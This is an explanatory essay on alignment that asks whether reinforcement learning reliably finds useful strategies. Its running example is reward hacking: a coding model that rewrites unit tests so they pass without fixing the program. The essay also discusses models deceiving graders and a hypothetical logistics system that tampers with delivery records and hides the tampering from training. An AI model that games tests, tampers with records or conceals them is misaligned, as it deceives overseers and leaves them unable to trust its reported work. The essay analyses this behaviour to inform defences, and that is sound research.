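# Should a model trained to do a task well be expected to learn the useful strategies available to it?

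## What is being claimed?

Developers train a modern AI system with a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model to improve its score on some measure. Many researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what their designers intend, infer from this that a capable training process should be expected to adopt any available strategy that would raise the training score, whether or not the designers had it in mind. This prediction, "the expectation" for short, comes in versions of very different strength, even though it sounds close to a truism. Evidence that would support one version may be nearly irrelevant to another.

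### Training in outline

In *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra describes machine learning as searching over programs rather than writing one by hand. Her simplest example is a straight line, y = ax + b, which might predict ice cream sales from the temperature. The blanks a and b are parameters, and each choice of values gives a different candidate model. A neural network is a much larger template of the same sort. It combines a list of input numbers into weighted sums, passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, and repeats this layer by layer. The weights are its parameters. Cotra's teaching example of a network has ten, while the largest networks in regular use when she wrote had hundreds of billions.

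To choose among candidates, training needs a number to push up or down, which is the training objective. For a program that labels photographs it might be the share of correct labels, and for a program that plays a game it might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The usual way to improve it is gradient descent. For every parameter, the computer works out how the objective would change if that parameter rose a little while the others stayed put. The full list of answers is the gradient, and the update moves all the parameters slightly in the helpful direction:

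new θ = θ + η ∇J(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, J for the training objective, ∇J for its gradient and η for a small step size. If J is a loss, which training minimizes, the plus becomes a minus, hence the name "descent". Each step changes the model only slightly, and the gradient carries no information about a model with very different parameters that would score even better.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A model acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and changes so as to collect more reward over the long run (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, *AI Finds A Way*, 2026). Researchers call the model a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible action or answer a probability. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, sampled from the policy. The training objective is the average reward over rollouts, J(θ) = E[R(τ)], where τ is a rollout drawn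 from the policy with parameters θ and R(τ) is its reward. Current language models first learn from vast amounts of internet text, then go through reinforcement learning on skills such as mathematics and coding. The base model is the model before the reinforcement learning under study.

A company might train a model to fix bugs in software. Each training task consists of a program with a bug and a set of unit tests, which are short scripts that run a piece of code and check the output. The model reads the files, edits them and stops. A script then runs the tests and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. The test files aren't locked, so the model can also get the reward by rewriting the tests so that they always pass.

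The intended task in this example is to repair the program, and the training objective is the rate at which tests pass. The two agree on most honest attempts, but a model that rewrites the tests can make them all pass without repairing the program. This kind of opportunity is a loophole, and earning reward through it is reward hacking.

A more careful company would lock the files, but some gap between objective and task is hard to avoid. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, gave the basic reason in an interview with Daniel Filan. Whatever the task is, somebody must eventually translate it into a signal for gradient descent. His example is a system that runs warehouse logistics. Measurements of how well deliveries went go back to a data centre and enter a training run, perhaps months later. Anything that improves the measurements improves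 the signal, including tampering with the record of delivery times.

### The argument

Here, a strategy is a recognisable way of handling a task, described only by what the model does. "Overwrites the test file" fits this definition, but "tries to cheat" doesn't because it adds a claim about motive. The argument has three premises.

1. The strategy is useful: it scores higher on the training objective than what the model now does.
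2. The strategy is available: it is within reach of this training process from this starting model.
3. The training process is good at finding improvements, as the model's success at the task shows.

Conclusion: expect the trained model to use the strategy.

Invented figures show how this applies to the coding model. Suppose the base model repairs the program in 30 of every 100 honest attempts, and edits the tests instead in about 1 rollout in 100. An honest attempt scores 0.3 on average, and an edited test file scores close to 1. Usefulness is the easiest premise to check, because an engineer can rewrite the tests by hand, run the scoring script and see the score. The base model's occasional test edits give some support to the availability premise. Suppose also that after a few weeks of training the model repairs 80 programs in 100, having picked up many debugging habits that nobody taught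 it. According to the argument, it would be odd if training found all those habits but missed a simpler, higher-scoring strategy that was also available.

Success at a task shows that training found some improvements, but not that it will find any particular one. A method that is very good at strengthening common habits may be poor at building on a rare one. Success is therefore inductive evidence that training will find a given strategy, and the evidence is stronger when that strategy is similar to those training has already found.

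Usefulness also changes during training. At the start, rewriting the tests earns 0.7 more reward than an honest attempt. Once the model repairs 80 programs in 100, the advantage is only 0.2, and a model that repaired every program would gain nothing by rewriting the tests. Likewise, a model that always rewrites the tests already gets full reward, so better debugging would not raise its score. Two strategies can therefore both be useful at the start, and learning either one can remove the reason to learn the other. Penalties also affect usefulness. If reviewers catch half of the rewritten tests and score each of those −1, the strategy earns zero on average and the first premise is false.

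### Welcome and unwelcome strategies

None of the premises is about what the designers want, so the argument applies equally to a strategy whether or not they would want the model to learn it.

Move 37 is the standard example of the welcome kind of strategy. In the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo played a shoulder hit on the fifth line. David Silver, who was in Seoul with DeepMind's team, says in an interview reproduced by Dharna and colleagues that players learn early to use this move only on the third or fourth line. Some onlookers thought the operator had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game and has since become part of Go knowledge. Silver attributes it to a learning process that constantly tries new strategies, keeps whatever works well for the program in its current form, and accumulates millions of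 such small discoveries.

AlphaGo also searched ahead through possible moves while it played, so training alone did not produce Move 37. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, is a cleaner case. Silver says that over 40 days of training against itself, it found the corner openings people had refined over thousands of years, then dropped some of them in favour of openings no human knew.

In both Go and the case of the rewritten tests, training rewards a strategy that the designers did not foresee. Dharna and colleagues write that "the same optimization process drives both paradigm-shifting breakthroughs and pathological exploits". Winning is very nearly the intended task in Go, so a strange way of winning is still a success. But passing tests is only a proxy for producing working software, and code that passes them in a strange way may be worthless. Developers therefore have to change what earns reward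 or which strategies are available, since they cannot simply ask for a training process that finds the good surprises and misses the bad ones.

### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that training will find useful strategies may mean any of the following.

The universal claim is that a model will learn every useful strategy available to it in training. A single well-documented exception refutes this, and the coding example gives a reason to expect exceptions, since one useful strategy can crowd out another. Few careful writers need a claim this strong. We state it mainly because people who talk loosely about models learning "whatever gets reward" can end up making it, and because critics sometimes refute it and think they have refuted the weaker claims too.

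The claim is that one should presume a model will learn a useful strategy available to it in training unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. Locked test files or a reviewer who reads every edit would be a specific reason, but a general feeling that the model seems well behaved would not. Cotra takes roughly this position in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, where she argues that training on human feedback pushes a capable model towards whatever raises its reward, including deceiving its graders. In the *Appendices* to that essay, she puts the burden of proof on people who expect a powerful model to pass over a rewarded strategy. In her view, they are claiming to know a particular way in which gradient descent falls short, and she would like to see them demonstrate that knowledge.

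She describes a kind of demonstration that would change her views a lot if there were many examples across different domains. Researchers first show that a model has some capability, such as recognising the colour red. They then describe a course of reinforcement learning that seems to favour using that capability, such as rewarding the model whenever it approaches a red object. They predict that the model will instead do some other particular thing, such as approach purple objects, because gradient descent leads to that more naturally, and they turn out to be right.

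Cotra's test is reasonable, though stricter than it needs to be. Suppose researchers identified twenty loopholes that were plainly useful and available, and the model learned eight of them, but nobody could say in advance which eight. No doubter would have passed the test, yet the presumption that a model learns such strategies would still be a bad guide, because it would have been wrong about twelve of the twenty. The most direct evidence about the presumption is the share of strategies, identified beforehand as useful and available, that the model went on to learn.

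We cannot estimate that rate from collections of striking cases. Dharna and colleagues gathered 26 anecdotes representing the work of more than 100 researchers, which show that models learn unforeseen strategies in many branches of machine learning. But they chose the anecdotes because something surprising happened, and people don't submit accounts of loopholes that a model never used.

Under the planning rule, those who oversee a model should plan as if it will learn the strategy. This is a claim about what to do, and it can be right even when the strategy will probably not appear. Let p be the probability that training adopts the strategy, L the loss if it does and nobody has prepared, and C the cost of preparing. If preparation would prevent the loss, preparing is worthwhile whenever p × L is greater than C. Locking the test files might take an engineer an afternoon, and a spoiled training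 run might waste weeks, so a probability of 5% would be enough. The relevant evidence is therefore largely about the sizes of L and C. An experiment in which models leave a loophole alone lowers p, but p has to fall a long way before the advice changes. The rule's weakness is that overseers can imagine more strategies than they can prepare for, so even a cautious planner needs some view of which strategies are more likely.

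In Christiano's warehouse example, suppose the system tampers with the delivery figures once, and the designers catch it, correct the record and train on the episode. The model might learn to get on with the logistics, or it might learn that if it tampers with the figures, no report of the tampering must ever reach the training data. Christiano told Filan that the concern is a model that learns the second lesson, but he did not say that training must produce one. An overseer can prepare for such a model without settling how likely it is. The preparation may be hard, since, as jessicat points out in *Informed oversight*, supervising an agent that maximises a reward the overseer controls can be difficult even if the overseer is smarter than the agent.

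The best-known doubter is Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, whose post *Reward is not the optimization target* argues against assuming that training on reward produces an agent that pursues reward. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. A later note limits the post to one family of methods, which adjust a policy directly from the reward it collects without building a model of the environment. A coding model that rewrites its tests in one training environment has shown one instance of this pattern, which is not enough to show that it chooses reward reliably. So one could accept Turner's conclusion about what agents pursue and still presume that the coding model will learn to rewrite its tests. Turner and Christiano have argued directly about a narrower question that matters to both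 positions, which is how strongly a higher score, by itself, supports a prediction about what training will produce.

### The danger of an empty claim

All three versions refer to available strategies, and they become circular if "available" means "what training finds". Suppose one team trains the coding model for a month and it never touches the test files, while another team's model rewrites its tests within a week. If a defender of the expectation says that rewriting the tests was not available to the first model, and counts the second as a success, the defender is claiming only that training finds what it finds. "The survival of the fittest" has the same problem if survival is the only measure of fitness. "Capable" can cause a similar problem. If a defender concludes from every missed loophole that the training process was not capable enough, no evidence can count against the third premise.

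The solution is to choose a criterion for availability before anyone knows the outcome. In the coding example, a team might sample 10,000 rollouts from the base model and call the strategy available if at least one of them rewrites the tests. Or it might instruct the base model to rewrite the tests and see whether it can. These criteria could give different results, since a model may be able to do something when asked that it never does unprompted. In Cotra's proposed experiment, researchers first show that the model has the capability, then make a prediction, and then train the model. She asks this of people who doubt the presumption, but people who defend it should follow the same procedure.

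The claim depends on how likely a strategy must be before training to count as available. A policy gives some tiny probability to almost any sequence of edits, so if any probability above zero counts, nearly every strategy is available and the expectation will fail constantly. If the base model must already rewrite the tests in half its rollouts, the expectation will usually come true, but an overseer could learn almost as much by glancing at the base model. The useful predictions are about strategies that are rare before training but become common during it.

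## How does training come to adopt a strategy?

A rare strategy becomes common if repeated training updates raise its probability. How readily that happens depends on where the answers used in training come from. In supervised learning, developers supply the right answers and training makes the model more likely to give them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and developers only score them.

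Suppose a model handles a task with strategy s a fraction p of the time, and in its usual way otherwise. Language models compute a score, called a logit, for each option, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With two options, a single logit z is enough:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A small rise in z raises p by p(1 − p) times that amount, so p barely changes when it is close to 0 or 1.

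If a supervised dataset contains demonstrations of s, training maximizes log p, where p is the probability that the model uses s. The gradient with respect to the logit z is 1 − p, so at p = 0.001 it is 0.999, close to its maximum of 1. The model doesn't need to have produced s itself, because the data supplies the examples. Cotra compares gradient descent to trying every possible direction at once instead of sampling a few, and the comparison suits this case well.

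It suits reinforcement learning less well. The basic method, policy gradient, samples some rollouts, scores them, and makes each one more likely or less likely according to how its reward compares with the average. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the exact average of these updates for a policy that chooses among a fixed set of actions. The gradient for the logit of action a is

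π(a) × (r(a) − average reward)

where π(a) is the action's probability and r(a) its reward. At a probability of 0.001, the first factor makes the push a thousand times weaker than the reward difference alone would suggest. A real training run also has to estimate this average from a limited number of rollouts. If none of them uses s, the reward for s never enters the calculation. The update may still shift p as a side effect of changing other behaviour, but the direction of that shift has nothing to do with how well s would have scored.

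Developers can combine the two kinds of training. When a model almost never solves a problem, they often have it imitate an expert's solutions, as Jiang, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. In the two-strategy case, a few demonstrations of s would restore the strong supervised gradient.

### How long a rare strategy takes

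Let D be the reward advantage of s, meaning its average reward minus that of the model's usual approach. The training objective is then a constant plus D × p, and its gradient with respect to z is D × p(1 − p). Because p moves p(1 − p) times as fast as z, following the gradient gives

dp/dt = D[p(1 − p)]²

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives a law of this form for a language model that gives either good or bad answers. The factor p(1 − p) appears twice, once because a rare strategy seldom earns its reward, and once because the softmax turns a given change in the logit into only a small change in probability. Here t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates, so times in this model are not step counts.

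Integrating from a starting probability p₀ up to one half gives the waiting time:

T = (1/D) × [(1 − 2p₀) / (p₀(1 − p₀)) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)]

The wait is about 1,013/D for p₀ = 0.001 and about 1,000,000/D for p₀ = 0.000001. When p₀ is small, the first term dominates and the wait is roughly 1/(p₀D), so a strategy that starts a thousand times rarer takes about a thousand times longer.

This slowness comes partly from how the method measures the size of a step. Plain policy gradient counts changes in the parameters, while natural gradient counts changes in the policy's probabilities. In the two-strategy case, natural gradient divides the plain gradient by p(1 − p), which leaves dz/dt = D, and therefore

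dp/dt = D × p(1 − p)

This is the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, in which a type spreads in proportion to its current share and to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) compares it with the policy gradient equation and attributes the slow growth of rare actions under policy gradient to an extra probability factor in that equation. The waiting time under natural gradient is ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)/D, which is 6.9/D when p₀ is one in a thousand and 13.8/D when it is one in a million.

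The table splits the wait from 0.001 into stages, with D = 1. The last column is for supervised learning on demonstrations of s. The figures are illustrative. A unit of training means something different in each column, so the useful comparison is down a column.

| Rise in p | Plain policy gradient | Natural gradient | Supervised learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 905 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 95 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
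| 0.1 to 0.5 | 13 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Total | 1,013 | 6.9 | 7.9 |

Under plain policy gradient, nearly nine tenths of the wait passes before s appears in 1 rollout in 100. Halfway through the wait, p is only about 0.002, and an engineer who read 100 rollouts would probably find no example of s. The climb from 10% to 90% then takes only about 27 units. The strategy grows the whole time under the same reward and learning rule, but its growth rate depends on how common it already is.

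Natural gradient makes this contrast much smaller, because each tenfold rise takes about the same time. The takeover can still look abrupt on an ordinary graph, where 0.001 and 0.01 are both indistinguishable from zero.

Actual language model training matches neither column exactly. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) describes natural policy gradient as the prototype for many practical methods, including the widely used PPO, which limits how far each update can move the policy. But the algorithms companies run differ from this prototype, and a language model has no single logit for "rewrite the tests". The waiting time for a very rare strategy is therefore uncertain by orders of magnitude, even when D and p₀ are known.

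### When a third strategy gets there first

So far D has been constant, but in the coding example the advantage of rewriting the tests shrinks from 0.7 to 0.2 as the model learns to debug. Starting from 1 rollout in 100, the wait under plain policy gradient would be about 155 units if the advantage stayed at 0.7 and about 540 if it stayed at 0.2.

Mei and colleagues give an example with three actions whose rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The policy initially chooses them with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. At first, the second-best action's logit rises more than four times as fast as the best action's, because the policy samples the second-best action more often. If the second-best action takes over, the best action's advantage falls to only 0.1, which slows its growth.

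Mei and colleagues prove that policies of this simple kind still converge to the best action if training uses the exact gradient. They also show that the remaining shortfall in reward after t updates is at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability that the best action has at any point. If c is 0.001, the bound is uninformative until at least a million updates. The theorem therefore supports the expectation in the limit of unlimited training, but gives little support to a prediction about a run of a few hundred steps.

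When two strategies earn equal reward, plain policy gradient makes the more common one even more common relative to the other. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a policy that mixes several fixed sub-policies. So even a strategy with the highest achievable score may disappear because another equally good one was more common at the start. Under the replicator equation, the two would instead keep their initial ratio.

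Barzdukas and colleagues also tested whether a real language model behaves like such a mixture. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, to answer multiple-choice questions as either of two personas. "Alice" answered correctly when the prompt began with the label "Distribution: A" and refused under label B, while "Bob" did the opposite. After this supervised stage, the model used each name about half the time. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning only on questions with label A, rewarding correct answers regardless of the name used. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell from 0.40 to zero under label B, although the questions were the same.

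This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can reweight strategies a model already has, but weak evidence about rare strategies. The experimenters built the two personas themselves and started each at about 50%, where the equations predict fast change.

### Whether the strategy turns up at all

The equations describe average updates, as if every rollout contributed exactly its expected share. A real batch either contains s or doesn't. If each rollout uses s independently with probability p, the chance of at least one occurrence in n rollouts is

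1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each rollout has a 0.001 probability of using a strategy, the chance that at least one rollout in a batch uses it is 40% for a batch of 512 and 87% for a batch of 2,048. Larger batches make it more likely that a given update has an example of the strategy to reinforce, but they help little when the strategy is rare enough.

By default, the coding experiments in *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) used 16 prompts with 16 rollouts each per step, or 256 rollouts, and the average run had about 230 steps. A strategy with a constant probability of one in a thousand per rollout would appear in about 23% of such steps and about 59 times in a whole run. At one in a million, it would have about a 6% chance of appearing at all during the run.

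The softmax gives every possible output a probability above zero, so training can in principle reach any of them. Jiang and colleagues point out that, in practice, a limited sampling budget puts extremely unlikely outputs out of reach. This formula explains why the starting probability matters so much, but experiments are needed to determine how much reinforcement learning can add to what the base model already does.

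### What GRPO does with a single success

Many developers now train language models with GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. It builds the comparison between rollouts into the algorithm:

1. Take a prompt and sample a group of G rollouts from the current policy.
2. Score each rollout.
3. Subtract the group's average reward from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage.
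4. Make rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

GRPO also uses clipping, a method from PPO that limits how much one update can change a rollout's probability. Rad and colleagues find that clipping hardly affects the average direction of learning when steps are small.

Suppose the reward is 1 or 0 and exactly one rollout in the group succeeds. The average reward is 1/G and the standard deviation is √(G − 1)/G, so the advantage of the success is

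(1 − 1/G) / (√(G − 1)/G) = √(G − 1)

If only one of G attempts succeeds, its advantage is √(G − 1), which is 3.9 for G = 16 and 7.9 for G = 64. Each failure gets a small negative advantage of −1/√(G − 1). Without the division by the standard deviation, the lone success's advantage could never exceed 1.

A successful rollout's advantage depends on how the rest of the group did, not on whether it repaired the program or rewrote the tests. A test rewrite that passes while 15 honest attempts fail has an advantage of 3.9. If four of those honest attempts also pass, the advantage drops to about 1.5, and if every rollout passes, it is zero. Training therefore reinforces a rare loophole most strongly on problems that the model can't yet solve honestly. When every rollout fails, all the advantages are also zero, and the prompt affects the update only through any penalty terms.

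The two-strategy model shows how individual successes add up until s takes over. Suppose s always earns 1, the alternative always earns 0, G is 16 and the learning rate is 1. At p = 0.001, only about one group in 63 contains a success. When one does, the update multiplies the odds of s, p/(1 − p), by about 1.27. The next success takes about 50 groups on average, and the one after that about 39. Each success shortens the wait for the next, until almost every group contains several.

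Averaged over all possible groups, p reaches one half after about 270 updates with groups of 16 and about 140 with groups of 64. Under Rad and colleagues' equation for GRPO with an error-free grader, p changes at the rate [p(1 − p)]^(3/2) and reaches one half after only about 63 updates. The equation uses the true standard deviation instead of one estimated from a small group. Small groups miss most of this speedup because a lone success in a group of 16 can't have an advantage above 3.9, however rare the strategy is.

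With larger groups, the takeover happens after fewer updates. Deng and colleagues also saw reward hacking become common earlier in some runs that used more rollouts per prompt. But in the toy model, the small group needs fewer rollouts, about 4,300 compared with about 9,000 for the larger group. A claim that bigger groups find loopholes "faster" should therefore state whether it counts updates or rollouts.

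### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the model that training began with. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. Training then maximizes

average reward − β × KL(new policy, starting policy)

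where β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximizes this gives each output a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof. The formula is older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to work in control theory from 2005 and 2007, which researchers training language models later rediscovered.

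For two strategies the derivation takes one line. Raising p slightly adds D to the reward per unit of p, and it adds β × [ln(new odds) − ln(starting odds)] to the penalty. At the optimum these are equal, so

new odds of s = starting odds × exp(D/β)

If p₀ = 0.001 and D = 1, then with β = 0.1 the odds of s rise by a factor of about 22,000, which brings its probability to about 96%. With β = 0.5, the factor is only 7.4 and the probability stays under 1%. The probability reaches one half when β is about 0.145. These numbers are illustrative, but because the odds depend exponentially on 1/β, a modest reduction in the penalty can make a strategy that should stay rare after training the dominant one.

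Natural gradient without a penalty multiplies the odds of s by exp(Dt) after t units of training. Training with a drift penalty of strength β therefore leads to the same odds as stopping natural gradient at t = 1/β, which is 10 units for β = 0.1 and 2 units for β = 0.5. The probability of s takes 6.9 units to reach one half, so it passes that level only with the weaker penalty.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a more general version for any number of strategies. If the best strategy earns enough more reward than the runner-up, relative to β, the optimum puts nearly all its probability on the best one. A fixed penalty therefore can't rule out a loophole taking over unless developers know roughly how much reward the loophole could bring. If they choose β after looking only at the honest strategies, it might be too small for a loophole they hadn't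 thought of.

Deng and colleagues used β = 0.001 by default. GRPO rescales rewards before weighing them against the penalty, so the formula for the odds doesn't carry over exactly. Still, with this β, D/β would be 1,000 for an advantage of 1, and the penalty would barely limit where training could end up. But we can't tell from the optimum how long training takes to approach it, and the model may never sample a strategy that a weak penalty permits.

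### Other prompts, noise and longer strategies

The two-strategy model treats each prompt as if it had a logit of its own, but all prompts share the same network. An update that makes one rollout likelier also changes the probability of others. Huang and colleagues give a first-order formula for this effect. Let Uᵢ be the gradient of the log-probability of rollout i. If training updates on rollout j with advantage Aⱼ, the log-probability of rollout i changes by about

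η × Aⱼ × (Uᵢ · Uⱼ)

where η is the learning rate. When the dot product is positive, reinforcing one rollout reinforces the other as well. Huang and colleagues define a strategy as a set of rollouts that rise and fall together in this sense. They checked the definition on correct solutions to mathematics problems from an open model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Pairs of solutions that used the same method were much more positively coupled than pairs that used different methods. This supports treating "rewrites the tests" as one thing that training can strengthen, even though no two such rollouts have exactly the same text.

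Coupling between prompts matters even more. Suppose a model sometimes rewrites the tests on one easy problem but never does so on a hundred others. Rewarding it on the first problem can make test rewriting more likely on all the rest, so a strategy can spread to prompts where training has never sampled it. Reinforcement learning still needs a rewarded example, but it can come from a different prompt. Deng and colleagues found that the starting rate of reward hacking did not by itself determine when it became common. They then built a simulator to predict the timing, and it includes this kind of spread.

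Noise in the reward has a simpler effect. If the grader wrongly fails some correct programs and wrongly passes some incorrect ones, the advantage of correct code is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. If the rates add up to 0.5, the advantage is halved, and under plain policy gradient the wait doubles. If they add up to more than 1, the advantage is negative and training favours incorrect code. Rad and colleagues tested this by corrupting the rewards of a small Qwen model that was learning to write Python. Accuracy rose with training when the error rates summed to less than 1 and fell when they summed to more. Their errors were random, whereas a loophole is a systematic error that always favours the same strategy. Random errors can slow the learning of a loophole by making its reward less dependable, but a grader with a low overall error rate can still give one exploit full marks.

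Sampling noise makes the timing unpredictable. Rad and colleagues compare this noise to genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies in a small population. Two runs with the same settings can sample their first few examples of a rare strategy at very different times, and the difference persists because early successes speed up later ones. The waiting times in the table are therefore typical values, and real runs would scatter around them.

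A strategy usually consists of several choices. To rewrite the tests, the coding model might have to look for the test file, open it, and change its contents. If each of these has a probability of 0.1 given the one before, the whole sequence has a probability of 0.001, the same as the single choice in the table. But rewarding the complete sequence strengthens all three choices at once, so under plain policy gradient the time for its probability to reach one half is about 475/D, compared with 1,013/D for the single choice. Training on other tasks may shorten this further. If honest debugging often requires reading the test file, ordinary training will make the first two choices common and leave only the last one rare.

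## When is a strategy available to training?

A strategy's starting probability has a large effect on how long training takes to adopt it, but doesn't settle whether training can adopt it at all. A strategy may be common and earn nothing extra, or it may be too rare to appear in any sample and still be within reach through simpler steps. Four conditions cover these cases, and engineers can check each of them, at least roughly, before a run begins:

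1. The network can represent the strategy, meaning that some setting of its parameters would carry it out.
2. The policy samples the strategy, or samples partial steps towards it that earn reward themselves.
3. The strategy earns more reward than its rivals in the comparisons that training makes.
4. Nothing that the model learns earlier shuts the strategy out.

### Checking the conditions

Engineers seldom have reason to doubt that a network can represent test rewriting. They can tell the coding model to rewrite the tests, or train a copy of it on a few demonstrations. If either works, the network can represent the strategy. Failure is weaker evidence, since a better prompt might have succeeded. Limits outside the network can also make a strategy unavailable. If the environment ends every rollout after 256 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) and rewriting the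 tests takes 300, the model can't finish rewriting them, whatever its parameters are.

A network can also represent a strategy that rarely shows up in its output. In *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, Altabaa and Lafferty (2026) studied models that can use several strategies to solve tasks such as sorting a list or finding a path through a grid. Before any training to separate the strategies, the researchers could decode information about the strategy from a model's hidden states, the internal numbers that pass from layer to layer.

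Even if a model can represent a strategy, reinforcement learning can strengthen it only if the model tries it and is rewarded. For test rewriting, this depends a lot on how the script awards partial credit. Suppose a program fails all five of its tests. If the reward is 1 for passing all five and 0 otherwise, disabling one test earns nothing, and the model has to find the complete strategy by chance. If each passing test is worth 0.2, disabling one test earns some reward, and training can build from there to the complete strategy.

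Finding no examples of a strategy in a sample is only weak evidence that it won't come up in training. If 10,000 rollouts from the base model contain no rewritten tests, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the 95% confidence level. A training run the size of Deng and colleagues' has about 59,000 rollouts, so at that rate it would contain about 18 examples.

The condition about rivals depends on how the algorithm compares rollouts. For GRPO, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, work out the effect on any feature a rollout might have, such as opening the test file. In a group of G rollouts of which n succeed, let k⁺ be the number of successes with the feature and k⁻ the number of failures with it. Leaving aside clipping and the drift penalty, the push on the feature is proportional to

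k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

The push that training gives a feature is the feature's share among the successes minus its share among the failures. Suppose 8 of 16 rollouts pass. If the model opened the test file in 6 of the passing rollouts and 6 of the failing ones, the push is zero. If it rewrote the tests in 3 of the passing rollouts and none of the failing ones, the push is 0.375. If it passed in another 3 by hard-coding the expected outputs, that exploit gets the same push. An engineer could reasonably predict that the model will learn one of these exploits, but would need to know their starting rates to guess which.

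It is hardest to check in advance whether earlier learning will shut a strategy out, because that depends on the training run itself. A model that learns to debug well, for example, can stop gaining anything from rewriting the tests. Training can also make a model stop sampling a strategy that is still useful. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La et al., 2025) describes a case of this in the Qwen2.5-Math models, which solve problems either by writing code or by reasoning in ordinary language. Ordinary language was more accurate on the training problems at the start, and the models used code less and less as training went on. Code had been more accurate on Minerva, one of the test sets, and the models got worse at the Minerva problems that suited it.

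On easy problems, a coding model might learn to repair programs without looking at the tests. It could then stop opening the test file on hard problems too, even though rewriting the tests there would have earned more reward. Short pilot runs with the training problems in different orders give some idea of whether this will happen.

### Does reinforcement learning only strengthen what is already there?

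Researchers disagree about how much the sampling condition limits what training can find. Some think reinforcement learning for language models only strengthens strategies the base model already produces. If so, a large enough sample from the base model would contain nearly every strategy that training could find, including loopholes. Others think training can build strategies that the base model would practically never produce.

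Much of the evidence uses a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large k. If a model solves each of two problems in 1% of attempts, its pass@1 is 1% and its pass@256 is 92%. If training then raises its success rate to 90% on one problem and cuts it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@256 falls to 50%.

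Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across mathematics, coding and problems that include images. They compared open models before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, using the same prompts and sampling settings. The trained models did better with few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In a separate run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

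Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success, since faulty reasoning sometimes produces the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the 25 hardest grade-school problems that the base model had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They conclude that the trained models' reasoning paths already exist in the base models. Part of the evidence for this is weak, because they measured how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model on only two problems.

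Nguyen and colleagues ran GRPO with three open models on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Their results on Minerva, in percent, were:

| Model | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@256 before | Pass@256 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16.8 | 24.0 | 70.7 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 11.6 | 29.4 | 66.9 | 60.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 8.3 | 15.8 | 49.3 | 50.7 |

Across all four of Nguyen and colleagues' test sets, pass@1 (the score with one attempt) rose in all 12 comparisons, and the score with many attempts fell in 10. They attribute the losses to interference between problems, in which updates that helped with some problems made correct solutions to others less likely. The problems that gained were mostly those the base model could already solve often.

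These results count against the universal claim, since training made some useful solutions harder to reach. They are much weaker evidence against the presumption. If a strategy appears once in a thousand attempts and training makes it the usual one, that counts in this dispute as only strengthening the strategy. The presumption predicts this same change for test rewriting.

Pass@k on mathematics problems may also understate what training can reach. The solution to one problem is often useless on others, so the model has to find it in the few rollouts on that problem. Rewriting the tests works on almost any coding problem with unlocked tests, so a success anywhere among tens of thousands of rollouts can be enough for training to start reinforcing it.

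Ordinary sampling can also be a poor guide to what the base model can do. Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Knows Another Way*, grouped solutions from Qwen2.5 models by their hidden states and found seven candidate strategies. They kept the five that the model could reliably produce when prompted with either worked examples or a short instruction. Without such a prompt, the model mostly stuck to one strategy on each problem. When every attempt in a group failed, extra attempts with the best alternative strategy solved more problems than the same number of ordinary attempts. However, the researchers picked the best alternative in hindsight, so this comparison gives an upper limit on how much switching could help.

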